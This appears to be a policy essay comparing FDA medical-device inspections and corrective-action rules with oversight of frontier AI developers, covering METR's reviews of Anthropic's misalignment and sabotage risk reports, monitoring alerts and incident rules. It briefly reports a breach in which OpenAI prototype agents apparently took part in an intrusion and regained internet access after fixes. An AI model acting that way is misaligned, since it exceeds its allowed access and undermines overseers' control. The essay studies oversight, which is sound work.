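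They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how a plant's recall rate depends on its circumstances. The rate at time t is h₀(t) × exp(βx), where h₀ is the baseline rate, x describes the circumstance, such as a repeat visit, and β is its estimated effect. If exp(β) is 1.57, the rate is 57% above the baseline.

Inspection results predicted later recalls well only on an investigator's first visit to a plant. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) reports that the risk of a later recall was 21% higher after the same investigator's second visit and 57% higher after the third. A plant that otherwise had a 10% chance of a recall in a given year would then have a chance of about 12% or 15%. Siemsen suggests that familiarity lets the plant relax its standards.

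The estimate for third visits is based on only 171 cases, compared with 1,285 second visits and 3,197 first visits, according to the study's online appendix. The study was also observational, and FDA did not assign investigators at random. If it tended to send the same investigator back to troubled plants, some of the extra recalls would have happened regardless of who went.

Ball and his colleagues estimate that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel, or $8,000 per recall. Even if they overestimated the benefit tenfold, rotation would cost far less than a recall of hundreds of thousands of insulin pumps.

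The better evidence on whether inspections prevent harm, as opposed to predicting recalls, comes from other industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied workplace safety inspections in California. Injury rates at inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% compared with similar uninspected workplaces, with no sign of job losses. Because the state had assigned these inspections at random, this is much stronger evidence that inspections change behaviour.

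Inspection results also depend on the inspector's circumstances. Ibanez and Toffel (2020) found that food-safety inspectors recorded fewer violations as their working day went on, so a regulator should be cautious about treating a clean inspection as proof of a good process.

Who pays the auditor matters too. In Gujarat, India, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central pool and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI regulator could copy this arrangement by collecting fees from developers and assigning the reviewers itself.

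### Oversight inside AI developers

At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. The committee can therefore compel changes, though its members are OpenAI directors. Its power is clearest over releases, and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

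Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue for the safety of its models, and has had some of them reviewed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) came with an internal review and a review by METR. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described a review process for models before internal deployment and included Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model may well spot a weak argument, but its review would not meet the medical device rule that auditors must be independent of the work they examine. Google DeepMind has an internal council for safety decisions.

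These bodies mostly judge a particular model or an argument about it. A device-style internal audit would instead check whether staff follow the procedures. At OpenAI, an auditor could take 20 serious monitoring alerts from the past quarter and check whether staff had cleared each one within 30 minutes or paused the activity, as the company's August plan requires. The auditor would not need to judge whether the model was aligned, and a board could easily understand the result.

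### What METR could see at Anthropic

On 20 October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

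Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test the argument and the evidence Anthropic had chosen, but not look for evidence it had left out. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. They say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review.

METR's access was already improving. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days earlier, announced that a METR team had started to receive access like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their publications. The company had also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

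Anthropic can still redact non-public information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and publish a table of what was missing, so readers know they are relying on METR's judgement. FDA, by contrast, can act on evidence that the public never sees.

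A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It disagrees about the company's early warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it. FDA could classify a similar finding as needing official action, while METR could only publish its finding.

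Outside review can still lead to changes. In May 2026 METR (2026) published two versions of a review of an earlier risk report, and the second took account of changes that Anthropic was expected to make. Preparing for review can also help. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the company's fourth cybersecurity incident while gathering transcripts for METR. METR has also compared developers in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

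Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees.

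The point about authority is right. Bank supervisors get their access from the law, and a bank cannot end it after an unwelcome finding. But Gyges goes too far in denying that METR is a check at all, because an organisation that publishes its disagreements with a developer makes it harder for the developer to claim that everyone agrees with it. Closeness between evaluators and developers is harder to judge. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, but Ball's results suggest that repeated contact can make an inspector less effective even without a financial tie.

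### Quality duties that already exist on paper

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international management standard for organisations that make or use AI. Its clause 10.2 closely resembles device CAPA. When a nonconformity occurs, the organisation must control and correct it, deal with the consequences, and decide whether it needs to remove the cause. It must then carry out any action needed, review whether that action worked, and keep records.

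Anthropic announced its certification to the standard in January 2025, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have certified particular AI services. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly audits, but each covers only a stated scope. If the scope of Anthropic's certificate included model training, its auditors could have asked for the corrective action file on the reward-code error. If it covered only the service that customers use, the error may have been outside what they could review. The standard is voluntary, and a certifier can do little more than withdraw the certificate.

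Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires a quality management system (QMS), but only from providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Design of a Quality Management System* explains that providing a general-purpose model alone does not trigger this requirement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, recommended in 2022 that these models have a QMS too, but legislators adopted its advice only in part. A frontier developer would come under Article 17 if it sold a high-risk system of its own.

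Article 17 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A provider that follows the supporting standard, EN 18286 (drafted as prEN 18286), can claim a legal presumption of compliance only once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

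The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer to committing frontier developers to corrective action. Signatories, who include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agree to analyse the root cause of a serious incident and tell the AI Office what they have done or plan to do about it. The code does not require them to check whether those measures worked, as device makers must.

The code is backed by the strongest power that any outside body has over frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, require safeguards, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before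 they reach the market. The Hugging Face prototype may therefore have been outside these powers, although they did cover one of the models it worked with.

California's SB 53 instead lets developers design their own safety practices and has government bodies verify their claims, an approach that Singer and colleagues call "trust but verify". A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A corrective action is therefore enforceable if the developer writes it into its framework, but would be much harder to enforce if it appears only in an incident report, as OpenAI's August plan did.

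### GovAI's proposal

In September 2026 GovAI recommended seven changes to the rules on AI incidents in US states and the EU. Most have a counterpart in device regulation.

| GovAI's recommendation | Closest device counterpart | Bearing on the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Reports of malfunctions that hurt nobody | Covers the June alert, two weeks before the attack |
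| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Design controls during clinical trials | Covers an unreleased prototype |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | FDA inspections for cause | METR had six days, within a scope OpenAI agreed |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent acted | Unique device identifiers | OpenAI took days to connect its agents to the intrusion |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Required device records | The transcripts lacked exact times |
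| Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports | Part 803's rule that a report is not an admission | Might have brought an earlier warning |
| Require plans to fix failures, follow them up and share the lessons | CAPA and follow-up inspections | Nobody outside OpenAI had to check its plan |

The last recommendation does the most to get reported problems fixed. A regulator that receives hundreds of incident reports but never checks whether the fixes were made has little more than a record of incidents. GovAI wants developers to plan their fixes and someone to make sure they carry them out.

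FDA's methods suggest how that could work. The developer would send its plan within 15 business days, with an owner, a due date and an effectiveness check for each action. A regulator or an appointed auditor would visit when the actions were due and test them. At OpenAI, for instance, the visitor could ask staff to use the new tool for stopping evaluations across the company, and time them. If the same kind of failure happened again, the developer's chief executive would have to personally certify the next fixes.

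The follow-up inspection would have to examine the cause of the failure as well as check that the fixes were made. An inspector who visited OpenAI on 7 July with a list of the fixes from 5 and 6 July would have found every item done, yet agents were back on the internet within a day. The inspector needs the authority to reject a plan that is too narrow, as FDA in effect did when it disputed Medtronic's estimate of the risk.

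### The case for an FDA-style regulator

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, went further in *Safe before Sale* (2023). It recommended that developers of the most capable models prove to a regulator that the models are safe before releasing them. The regulator would examine the evidence directly, with help from outside evaluators, and would continue its reviews after release. Mandatory industry fees would pay for the work.

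In 2024, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, traced much of FDA's power to its control over market entry, because companies will produce evidence if they need it to sell their products. It also pointed out that FDA checks whether a product works as well as whether it is safe. It is difficult to define what "works" means for a model with no single purpose.

These proposals are mainly about approving products. For the highest-risk devices, FDA can withhold approval if an inspection finds serious faults in the manufacturer's QMS. An approval required only before sale would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, but inspections could have if the law had extended to research and internal use.

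The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found serious failures in models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. This is evidence against critics' objection that a government would struggle to find inspectors who understand frontier models. FDA's practice of adding specialists to inspection teams partly answers the objection, though it is weaker evidence. Much of an inspection also needs little knowledge of machine learning. Anyone who can read an alert, a rule and a time stamp can tell whether staff paused a run when they were supposed to.

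Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a more serious objection because so few people have the expertise. One person credited in the report by Singer and colleagues on verifying developers' claims has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined OpenAI. FDA can rotate investigators at little expense beyond travel, but an AI regulator would have a much smaller pool of reviewers, and a new one might need months to learn a developer's systems. The regulator could keep a few specialists in place and rotate the person who leads the review and signs the findings.

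The cost of compliance would be hardest on small firms. *Design of a Quality Management System* cites warnings that only large technology companies may have the resources to comply with the EU's high-risk rules. Device regulation eases this burden by requiring less oversight of lower-risk products. FDA, for example, does not routinely schedule inspections of the makers of the simplest devices. An AI law could apply only above a threshold of computing power and revenue, as the strictest parts of SB 53 do. The developers above it could easily afford an audit. If the threshold never changed, though, smaller firms would gradually come under the same rules as computing got cheaper.

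The objection that oversight would slow development is strongest against approval before release, since every model would have to wait. Inspectors can examine records while work continues, and would delay a developer only if they found a problem serious enough to stop work. But FDA inspections have often been about two years apart, and a frontier developer may replace its models and much of its training software several times in that time. Inspectors would have to visit far more often, or work on site permanently as METR's team does, with access that the developer could not withdraw.
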